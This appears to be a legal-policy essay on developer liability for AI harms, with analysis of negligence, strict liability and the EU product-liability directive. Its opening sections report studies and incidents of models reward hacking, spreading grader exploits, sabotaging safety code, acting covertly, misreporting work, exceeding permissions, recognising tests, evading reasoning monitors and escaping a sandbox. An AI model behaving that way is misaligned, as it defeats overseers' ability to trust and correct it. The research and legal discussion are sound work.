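There is no agreed line between encouragement and flattery, so a developer must decide what counts as sycophancy before it can measure it. Users' ratings are the least expensive evidence of how a model performs, but they are misleading here because users rate flattering answers more highly. A developer that suppresses sycophancy may therefore make its product less popular, and it bears that loss itself even though part of the benefit goes to people whom the users might otherwise have harmed. Weapons filters pose this problem much less, because few paying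 customers want the content they block.

### Reward hacking

A 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues suggests that a model's cheating on coding tests can be more than a nuisance to its developer. They took a pre-trained model, told it about ways of cheating (through additional training documents or in the prompt), and trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic used for its real products. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also misbehaved in tests unrelated to cheating. When they set it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts corrected the model's behaviour in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a developer that tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

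Outsiders could not check the result on Anthropic's system, so *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* repeated the experiment with open models and publicly available training tools, and found some of the same effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) likewise found that misconduct rose only in training runs where the model learned to cheat.

Anthropic's researchers also found that telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting stops it from generalising from cheating to other misconduct, although it still cheats. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models that received this treatment scored about as well as models that had never cheated. The study also tried to instil the same idea beforehand by training a model on invented documents. The model then expressed the belief consistently, even in debate with someone arguing against it, but its cheating still generalised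 to other misconduct. A model's stated beliefs therefore seem to be weak evidence of how it will behave. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can leave in place misconduct that appears only in particular contexts.

Vaid's study of six models and 20,111 agents in 17 experiments shows that whether an agent cheats also depends strongly on what it sees its teammates do. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. It could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code solely to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. When Vaid let agents read a record of their teammates' work, 94 per cent of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted cheated too, against 4 per cent of those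 that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats deterred agents less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Although the record showed nearly all of them as rejected, 34 per cent of the agents who saw them cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat partly gives permission and partly demonstrates a method that passes the test, and that rejecting it removes only the permission.

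The same experiments suggest that whoever designs a team of agents can suppress some of this behaviour without changing the model. When one sentence in the instructions said that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated without having seen an example, compared with 4 of 68 when the sentence was left out. In another experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after an honest agent had posted a warning, and only two after a second warning. Warnings did much less once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Cheating also fell when a fresh agent took over. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem. Among fresh agents who had only their predecessor's notes, the figure was 39 per cent, close to the 32 per cent for agents who had never seen an accepted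 cheat.

Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. This is good evidence that training can suppress the behaviour in this setting, although the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5 per cent. The result may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid mentions another study in which an older Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the figures don't show how often an outbreak would start in ordinary work.

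*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which cheating arose spontaneously among 100 agents working together on 71 open problems. After nearly an hour, the agents had correctly solved 37. One agent then discovered a flaw in the automatic grader, and the exploit spread through the agents' shared library. Within 27 minutes, they had used it to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved.

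A developer can foresee that agents will exploit weak graders, but not which weaknesses they will find. It can block some cheating by keeping the grading program where agents cannot alter it. Cheating is easy to detect where a second, trusted check exists, but much harder to detect in work such as legal research or business strategy, where no program can determine whether an answer is correct.

### Covert misconduct

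A developer can more easily correct an agent that reports its cheating than one that conceals it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an attempt by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, to train concealment out of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. The researchers counted covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. They taught the models a short set of principles and trained them to reason about these before acting. The principles prohibit covert action and strategic deception, and require the model to refuse and alert a human if it cannot comply.

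Twenty-six evaluations with more than 180 simulated settings tested whether the training carried over to new situations. Other researchers had built these evaluations independently of the training material. Covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction for each model. Some of the remaining failures were serious.

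On conversations resembling ChatGPT's real traffic, the same training reduced deception, such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code, by much less. The rate fell by slightly more than half, from 31.4 per cent to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI cautions against comparing the two results directly because it measured them differently, and it does not fully understand the gap. One possible reason is that the trained models more often recognised that they were being tested. Covert actions became more common when researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and rarer when they inserted such thoughts. Part of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore not carry over outside tests.

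OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, are similarly mixed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two new models do better than their predecessors on demanding professional tasks. According to the safety documentation that thezvi quotes, they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle they had met. Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex* gives the example of a missing file that the model was supposed to edit. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made these omissions less common, so OpenAI can at least partly suppress the behaviour now that it knows to look for it. But a developer that looked only at task scores would have missed the change, because a model can evidently become better at its work without becoming more candid about it.

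The same documentation reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi considers the unchanged alignment scores a decline, arguing that the tests become more misleading as models improve. The scores alone cannot show whether this is right, but the increase in test recognition makes it plausible. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had already concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

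Good results on one test may also be a poor guide to results on another. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, which found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48 per cent of cases in a test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face breach, whereas GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. These findings are compatible because each test measured different conduct, but they mean that a score of zero on the developer's own test is weak evidence that a model will stay within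 its limits in general.

Here too, suppressing the behaviour can make a model less useful. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model carried on with tasks without permission and misreported what it had done. Mint describes a trade-off behind the decision: OpenAI wanted a model that would persist with difficult tasks, but persistence made it harder to keep the model within its authorised limits. Customers pay for agents that finish the job, so a developer has a commercial reason to choose persistence unless it expects to pay for any harm the agent causes along the way.

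External controls can help somewhat when training does not fully suppress a behaviour. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to reach a public chatbot during training. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The monitoring detected the breach, but the barrier had already failed, and a faster or more destructive agent could have done a great deal of damage before the run stopped.

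The table sets the five kinds of conduct against the four tests, as the evidence stood in December 2026.

| Conduct | Can the developer foresee it? | Detect it? | Change or block it? | Confirm that it has gone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | Yes, from a written list | Mostly, with filters | Largely, and at falling cost | Only against attacks tried so far |
| False statements | Yes, though not which falsehood | Where a reliable source exists | Yes, if the model answers fewer questions | For well-known facts, but hardly for obscure people |
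| Excessive agreement | Yes | Yes, with a dedicated test; user ratings mislead | Substantially, at some risk to popularity | Partly, because people disagree about what counts |
| Reward hacking | Yes, though not which flaw an agent will exploit | Where a trusted second check exists | Partly; rates vary widely by model and setting | Not by testing agents alone |
| Covert misconduct | In general terms | Unreliably | By a large factor in simulations, less in realistic conversations | Not with current methods |

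## Negligence and the question of what the developer could have done

A developer is liable in negligence only for failing to take reasonable care, so liability depends heavily on which behaviours developers can suppress. If no worthwhile precaution would have prevented the harm, the victim normally has no negligence claim.

### The steps of a claim

In August 2025 the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him. A plaintiff in such a case has to establish a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a causal link, harm that the defendant could have foreseen, and damage of a kind that the law compensates.

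When someone has died, duty is easy to establish because the general duty of care clearly covers bodily injury, so the parties argue mostly about breach. Ramakrishnan reports that the estate alleges OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week so that it could launch GPT-4o a day before Google's Gemini. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model passed. Neither side needs to explain what happened inside the model. Ramakrishnan points out that courts judge carmakers by their policies, release decisions and accident rates, and decide cases about human error without neuroscience.

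Causation is harder to prove, because the plaintiff must show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, not just that the model did. If OpenAI should have tested for longer, for example, the plaintiff must show that the extra weeks would have revealed the behaviour and that the company would then have changed the model. Weil thinks that plaintiffs will often fail here because nobody can trace the link through an opaque system. Ramakrishnan replies that courts tend to relax the rules of proof when strict ones would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In the *Zuchowicz* case of 1998, a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. This reasoning suits sycophancy better than concealed misconduct. Skipping a test for sycophancy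 clearly makes a sycophantic release more likely, but skipping one more round of tests for concealed misconduct may not change the risk much, since models can often recognise such tests.

Foreseeability rarely requires a defendant to have predicted the exact course of events, only the general kind of harm. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that even this becomes difficult when AI systems act on their own. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user may well be surprised. The developer has less excuse, because it has usually seen similar conduct in testing, and Ramakrishnan considers fraud by AI agents readily foreseeable for that reason. (A developer might therefore prefer not to look.)

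Finally, the plaintiff needs a loss that tort law recognises. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything. The company spends a lot of money investigating but has no remedy in tort, even if the same intrusion by a person would break computer-crime law. A developer may therefore owe no damages for an agent's near miss.

### Hand's test

The best-known definition of reasonable care comes from an American judge, Learned Hand. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, considered a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo of flour while its attendant was ashore. Should the owner have kept someone on board? Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). The owner was careless if

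B < P × L

The law professor Mark Grady defines P more exactly in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error* (1994), as the probability of harm that the precaution would have eliminated. Suppose a filter costs $1m and lowers the chance of a $50m loss from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. It removes 3 per cent of $50m, or $1.5m of expected harm, which is more than the filter costs, so a developer that leaves it out is careless. If the filter lowered the chance only to 4 per cent, it would remove $0.5m, and the developer could reasonably leave it out. If no safeguard affects the behaviour, P is zero for every safeguard, and the developer is not careless for omitting them.

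In the earlier example, a developer that spends $5m a year on safety is negligent, because another $1m would prevent about 2.3 harms of $1m each. A developer that spends $12m is not, because another $1m would prevent only about 0.9. Under Hand's test, a developer that exactly meets the standard is not liable for any of the harms that remain, which include the four that are unsuppressible and others that would cost too much to prevent. The test therefore creates liability for suppressible conduct only where suppressing it would cost less than the harm it would prevent.

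The price of a safeguard can fall, as it did for Anthropic's filters against weapons instructions, and the standard of care then rises. The burden of a safeguard also includes what users lose when it blocks harmless requests. Juries don't weigh these factors with a formula, though. Under California's standard instructions, they consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. In practice, a plaintiff does best by naming a particular safeguard that the developer could have used but didn't.

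### Keeping the system off the market

Not releasing a model would have prevented every harm it has done. If courts generally accepted this as a precaution, negligence would also cover conduct that the developer cannot suppress. In the worked example, withdrawing the system would cost the careful developer its $8.4m profit and prevent $11.2m of harm. Under Hand's test, keeping it running would therefore be negligent unless the benefits to other people made up the difference.

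In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm third parties. Weil answers that it isn't, because a court cannot name any reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take.

Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be a failure of care. Some judges have reasoned this way about other activities. Pennsylvania's highest court said in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 British case about a cricket ball that struck a passer-by, Lord Reid remarked that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI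 developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say that they took reasonable precautions, probably because the other argument might lead a jury to add punitive damages.

These precedents show that a court can find a release negligent, but they give little reason to expect that finding for a popular general-purpose model. The Pennsylvania court was describing a drug that nobody should take, and the cricket club won its case because the risk was small. When a plaintiff claims that merely making a product was negligent, the American Law Institute's guidance also lets judges consider wider social concerns and rule that no duty exists. For a model with hundreds of millions of users, the burden of withdrawal includes everything those users would lose. Plaintiffs have a better chance if they argue for a narrower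 precaution, such as a later release, an age limit or the removal of one capability. The Raine estate's complaint about a single week of testing takes this approach, because a jury could decide that the release should have been later without deciding whether ChatGPT should exist.

### The case for negligence, and a new duty

Ramakrishnan wants courts to keep negligence as the main basis of AI liability, largely because developers capture only part of the benefit their models produce. Suppose many people ask a model about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine, and a few use the answer to harm themselves. A developer that had to pay for every such case would train its model to refuse far too often. Under negligence, it pays only if its decision to answer was unjustified. Some supporters of strict liability would use subsidies to compensate developers for the benefits they don't capture,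 but a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to refuse this question.

Negligence also applies no matter how the harm came about. A model might injure outsiders while the developer is using it internally, or after someone steals its weights, and liability rules for commercial products may not cover either case. Ramakrishnan accepts that mistaken verdicts and legal costs can make developers too cautious under negligence as well, and suggests that judges could dismiss weak claims early.

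But negligence law has gaps. Ramakrishnan describes an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its user asked it to keep an online business profitable. Even if the developer had carelessly failed to test for this, the customer would probably have no negligence claim, because there is generally no duty to avoid causing strangers purely financial loss. In *Ultramares*, a 1931 New York case, a lender lost money by relying on company books that accountants had carelessly approved, and the court rejected its negligence claim. The same rule would protect the owner of an escaped parrot whose chatter persuaded a listener to buy bad shares, and existing law does not distinguish the parrot from the fraudulent agent. A child severely distressed by a chatbot's sexualised conversation would not normally have a negligence claim either.

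Ramakrishnan's first proposed fix is a new duty on developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things, such as committing fraud, that would be crimes or intentional torts if a comparable human did them. A broader duty would cover too much. If developers had to avoid causing any severe distress, users who had grown attached to GPT-4o could have sued when OpenAI retired it. If everyone had to avoid enabling fraud, a programming teacher might be liable for a pupil's fraud.

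The closest precedent is a 2023 New York decision, *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*. An investment bank's employee had defrauded an outsider, and the court let the victim sue the bank for negligent supervision, although the loss was purely financial. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour, that fraud was a particular risk. A developer's test results could similarly show that it knew or should have known of a risk, and Ramakrishnan adds that a developer is more closely connected to the wrong than an employer is, because it made the agent. Many developers have also promised governments that they will guard against such conduct.

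This duty would give more victims a claim without requiring more care than Hand's test does. A defrauded customer would still have to show that the developer had left out a worthwhile precaution, so developers would have a new reason to suppress fraud but wouldn't be liable for fraud they couldn't prevent. Courts might find it hard to decide what counts as fraud by a model. Fraud by a human requires an intention to deceive, so courts would have to decide which of a model's false statements resemble lies and which resemble honest mistakes. If they assumed the intention, any product feature a model made up could count as fraud.

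### Inferring carelessness from the malfunction

Ramakrishnan's second repair concerns proof. Ordinarily, a judge stops a negligence case before it reaches the jury if the plaintiff has no evidence of what the defendant did wrong. Ramakrishnan would let the case reach the jury on proof of a clear malfunction alone, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to commit suicide. A malfunction might mean conduct that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it, or conduct that violates a clear expectation of safety. The jury could then infer carelessness but wouldn't have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful.

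The proposal would make claims cheaper to bring and so raise what victims could get in a settlement. It would also help plaintiffs who cannot find an expert witness. Many of the people who understand these systems used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them, and independent testers rely on the developers for access to models.

Ramakrishnan's justification is that an egregious malfunction is itself strong evidence of negligence, because the developer either failed to use a safeguard that would have revealed the danger or knew of the danger and released the model anyway. The strength of this evidence depends on how often careful developers' models malfunction in the same way. In the worked example, a careful developer causes 11.2 harms a year and a careless one that spends only $5m causes 22. If all of these harms count as clear malfunctions and half of all developers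 are careless, about two thirds of the harms come from careless developers, so a jury that infers carelessness will usually be right. If only one developer in ten is careless, that share falls below a fifth and the jury will usually be wrong. Even when half of developers are careless, carelessness causes only about a third of the harms, because roughly half of the harms from careless developers would have happened anyway.

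The inference therefore becomes less reliable as the industry becomes more careful, unless research also reduces the harms that careful developers cannot prevent.

The second repair is not strict liability in law, because a developer that convinces the jury it took care still wins. Ramakrishnan concedes that it would bring negligence somewhat closer to strict liability in practice, and describes the developer's chance of persuading a jury after a catastrophic malfunction as meaningful but small. If the chance is small, the developer will expect to pay for most such malfunctions whether or not it could have prevented them. The second half of the justification also covers conduct that cannot be suppressed, because it applies to a developer that knew of a risk it could not remove and released the model anyway. The repair, especially in its stronger version, would probably work much like strict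 liability for egregious behaviour that nobody knows how to suppress, but it would change nothing for a wrong birthday or a mildly flattering reply.

This restores the incentive for safety research that ordinary negligence lacks, but it also brings back some of the overcaution that Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid.

### Lapses by careful people

Courts already hold careful people liable for some errors that no reasonable amount of care would eliminate. Grady cites a study estimating that drivers make an error every two miles and have a collision every 61,000 miles. Never missing a check would take an absurd degree of concentration, so even a sensible driver will occasionally fail to look. If the driver then hits someone, the court finds negligence regardless of how carefully the driver had looked over the past ten years.

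Grady calls such a lapse a compliance error and distinguishes it from a bad choice of precaution. Courts use Hand's test to decide how good an aircraft's cargo door must be and how often someone must inspect it. Once a court has decided that inspectors should check the door before every take-off, it normally treats one missed check as negligence, although even a reasonable inspector will forget once or twice in a career. In a 1931 case, an amusement park relied on an employee to brake each roller-coaster car before a curve. The employee failed to brake one car, which left the track, and the court held that this failure was negligence in itself. Grady describes this as a pocket of strict liability inside the negligence rule.

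Courts usually hold people liable for lapses without trying to separate reasonable ones from careless ones, because the two look the same afterwards and telling them apart would require examining the defendant's whole character. But they do excuse a driver who faints or sneezes, and a Colorado appeals court let a jury excuse a lawyer who had missed a filing deadline. Cooter and Porat argue in *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents* that liability for reasonable lapses distorts the incentives of doctors, drivers and manufacturers to take care.

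Grady's account applies directly to a developer's staff. If an engineer forgets to switch on a monitor or run a required test, the company can expect to pay, however good its record. It is less clear that a model's own lapse should count in the same way. The roller-coaster company was liable for its employee, but a model is not legally an employee, and Ramakrishnan opposes making developers liable for models as employers are for staff. Courts also have less need to judge a model from a single lapse, because a developer can run it through the same situation thousands of times and count the failures, whereas nobody can replay a driver's last ten years. These tests may still understate the failure rate if the model behaves better in tests than in use.

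Grady also explains when courts should infer negligence from an accident alone, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). One court let the jury infer negligence when an airliner vanished in good weather between Alaska and Seattle, but another did not when a crab boat vanished in good weather. An airliner has many safety systems that people must check repeatedly, so a missed check is a likely cause of a crash. A simple boat has fewer checks to miss and more ways to sink without anyone being at fault. Grady (2009) argues in *Unavoidable Accident* that new safety technology can, paradoxically, make a finding of negligence more likely, because it removes unavoidable accidents and adds routine checks that someone can forget.

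On this reasoning, the inference should depend on the behaviour. If an ordinary user gets instructions for making a nerve agent from a model without an elaborate attack, the case resembles the airliner, since good filters exist and somebody probably failed to install or maintain one. Concealed misconduct is closer to the crab boat, because careful developers still see it in their own models. Ramakrishnan's test would allow the inference in both cases, because it depends mainly on how bad the conduct was. But developers can't always prevent very bad conduct, and the inference is much fairer when they could have.

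### California's bar on blaming the machine

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which began as a bill called AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot use the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

By 2025, few defendants had tried arguing that an AI system was responsible for its own actions. The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for senators, found no example of this defence succeeding. It described one case, from Canada, in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

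The arguments that the statute leaves open matter more for learned behaviour. Defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and may argue that someone else was partly at fault. Legislators seem to have changed their minds about foreseeability. In May 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) quoted a prediction from an earlier analysis that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet then objected that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate amended the bill in September, and the final text expressly protects evidence of foreseeability.

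The Assembly committee also denied that the bill would impose strict liability, and a legal commentary on Mondaq interprets the enacted law the same way. The commentary advises companies to keep records of their testing and monitoring, since their defence will now have to rest on these records. The plaintiff still has to prove a breach, so a developer can win a negligence case in California by showing that no reasonable safeguard would have stopped its model. The developer has to base that argument on its own precautions and cannot use the model's independence as an excuse.

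## Strict and products liability for harm that care does not prevent

Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI assistant running a family's home that malfunctions, and the house burns down. If the developer had tested and restricted the assistant as thoroughly as anyone knows how, the family would normally recover nothing under negligence. American law has three ways for them to recover without proving the developer's fault. A court can treat the activity as abnormally dangerous, treat the model like an employee, or treat it as a defective product.

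### Abnormally dangerous activities

Under the American Law Institute's current test, an activity is subject to strict liability if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. An earlier version made common usage one of six factors for judges to weigh. Ramakrishnan points out that common usage now rules out strict liability.

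The first part of the test nearly describes unsuppressible conduct, which is the main reason for applying the rule to advanced AI. Weil makes this case for emergent behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. Renee Henson, another legal scholar whom Ramakrishnan cites, defends the rule for catastrophic harms from AI. The comparison with explosives has some force, because a handful of companies train the most powerful models and many of the people at risk are just going about their ordinary lives. Shavell's theory favours strict liability in such cases.

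Whether the activity is in common usage depends on how a court describes it, because training a frontier model is rare but using one is common. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers, which would make it harder to call their development uncommon. Strict liability could therefore stop applying just as the total danger grew. Shavell argued in 2018 that restricting strict liability to uncommon activities was a mistake, and a legislature could drop the restriction for AI.

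Courts have also generally refused to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. They reason that guns, for example, are dangerous because of improper use, not because of the sale. This is a good defence for a developer whose customer misuses a model, but a weaker one when an agent does harm on its own initiative, because nobody has misused the model.

Some supporters would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen but not sending emails efficiently. Ramakrishnan doubts that a court could classify the ability to find flaws in code, whether sophisticated or simple, without weighing risks against benefits, as it would in a negligence case. Few people would call a home assistant abnormally dangerous, so strict liability limited in this way would not help the family whose house burned down.

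### Treating the model like an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for torts its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. Several scholars propose making developers or users liable in the same way when a model does something that would be a tort if a person did it.

Vicarious liability for deliberate wrongs would directly cover conduct that developers cannot suppress. If a model hacked into bank accounts to make money for its user, the account holders would have to prove what the model did and what they lost, but they would not have to prove that the developer could have stopped it. They could also recover purely financial losses, which negligence law usually excludes. Ramakrishnan opposes vicarious liability overall but sees little conceptual difficulty in applying it to deliberate wrongs, since an agent that takes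 steps towards a goal has an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious.

The house fire is harder because the assistant did not mean to cause it. A court would have to decide whether the assistant itself had been negligent, which requires a standard of conduct. For a specialised system, the court could compare error rates, setting a diagnostic program against doctors or a self-driving car against human drivers. Ramakrishnan explains that this comparison stops working once most doctors use the same program, because its error rate is then the profession's error rate and the program can never fall below the standard. A general-purpose home assistant has no obvious human counterpart to compare it with.

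A court could instead compare the assistant with other AI systems, but Ramakrishnan finds no principled way to choose which ones. The court might choose systems with the same architecture, the same computing power or the same kind of task, and it might or might not include the software built around the model. The comparison would also tend to excuse conduct that no developer can suppress, because most comparable systems would share the fault and none of them would look worse than average.

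Vicarious liability has limits even for deliberate wrongs. Employers are not liable for wrongs unconnected with the job, so a developer might not be liable if an agent sent to buy party supplies defrauded a stranger in an unrelated conversation. A model also does not act on its developer's behalf once someone else has downloaded it and is running it.

The rule could also distort the choice of safeguards. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer can either train its model to refuse suspicious requests for help with hacking, or check users' identities before giving them a version that helps readily. Even if the identity checks prevent more harm, the developer has some reason to prefer training the model to refuse, because a court would judge how carefully the model behaved.

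### Defective products in American law

American courts have not settled whether AI models are products, although a federal trial court treated a chatbot as one in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Products liability also requires a commercial sale or distribution, so it does not cover harm from a model that escapes during internal use.

Liability is strictest for manufacturing defects. Herbosch argues that inadequate training data should count as one, which would make a developer liable for harm caused by bad data however carefully it had screened the data. Ramakrishnan doubts that a chatbot's malfunctions would usually qualify, because they are not confined to one faulty item. Herbosch's classification would also leave out much learned behaviour, such as false statements that arise from accurate data and behaviour that results from a badly chosen reward.

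Most claims would therefore be about design. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 guidance, the plaintiff generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. In this example there is no safer way to build the assistant, so the family's claim fails, just as it does in negligence. The guidance leaves room for an exception for extremely dangerous products with very little social value, but a popular home assistant hardly fits that description.

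California's version is more favourable to victims. Under its standard jury instructions, which Ramakrishnan quotes, once the plaintiff proves that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, the maker loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The feasibility of a safer design is only one of the factors. A jury could find for the family because it thought the assistant too dangerous for what it offered, even if nobody could have built a safer one. This is close to asking whether the product should have been on sale at all, which courts are reluctant to ask in negligence cases.

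Some states also use a consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Ordinary consumers don't expect a home assistant to burn the house down, so the family would probably win whether or not anyone could have prevented the fire. Ramakrishnan calls this test arguably the only truly strict form of liability for design, but adds that courts have mostly imposed it where the accident itself suggested carelessness. A judge might hesitate to apply it against a developer with an excellent record.

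The test also demands less of a product as people learn about its flaws. Once everyone knows that chatbots invent facts, a court may find that an ordinary consumer expects it, and a flaw that nobody can remove may no longer count as a defect. The test is also poorly suited to claims by bystanders. In *Gaines-Tabb* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer after someone had turned its product into a weapon, because the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect.

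### The European directive

The European Union has had strict liability for defective products since 1985, under rules written with physical goods in mind. Its *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces those rules for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that the old rules will continue to govern earlier products.

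An AI model may move from one regime to the other fairly quickly, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one. The directive's preamble applies this rule to software updates and to an AI system's continuous learning. Unless product-safety law sets another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also changes or increases the danger.

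The directive expressly makes software a product, including software used over the internet, and its preamble counts providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, though a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects. The definition of a manufacturer includes a business that develops a product for its own use, so the directive may cover some internal uses within the EU that American products liability does not.

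A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. The test considers the expectations of the public at large, so it suits bystanders better than the American test does. A warning cannot make a defective product safe, so a notice under the chat window that the model makes mistakes would not be enough. Victims do not have to show that a safer design existed.

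Courts must also consider whether a product can keep learning after its release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. This passage is mainly about learning after release, whereas sycophancy and reward hacking usually arise in training. The difference probably matters little, because the public is entitled to expect safety in both cases.

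Victims must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The court must presume causation when the defect typically causes that kind of damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, victims only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and they do not have to explain the AI system's inner workings.

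Developers can rebut all these presumptions, but only by showing that the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect or that something else caused the damage. Showing that they took care is not enough. The directive is therefore stricter than Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction rule for negligence, under which a careful developer can still win.

Under one defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance. The defence also does not cover known behaviours that developers cannot fully prevent, such as models inventing facts and flattering users. It is more likely to cover concealed misconduct that no available test could have revealed. A court would then have to decide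 whether that particular behaviour had to be discoverable, or whether general knowledge that models sometimes deceive their testers is enough to defeat the defence.

The defence for undiscoverable defects is likely to be narrower for a model that the developer hosts itself. The European Union's directive treats a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it, and knowledge that emerges during that time may count in deciding whether a defect was discoverable. The developer also cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect appeared after release if the defect came from software under its control. Member states can remove the defence by keeping existing national rules, or by adopting new ones for particular kinds of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest.

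The directive defines a defect broadly but covers only some kinds of loss. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. Under the directive, the family could claim for its house, but the owners of the emptied bank accounts could not claim, because purely financial loss is excluded. A company whose systems an agent had broken into could not claim either, because it is not a natural person.

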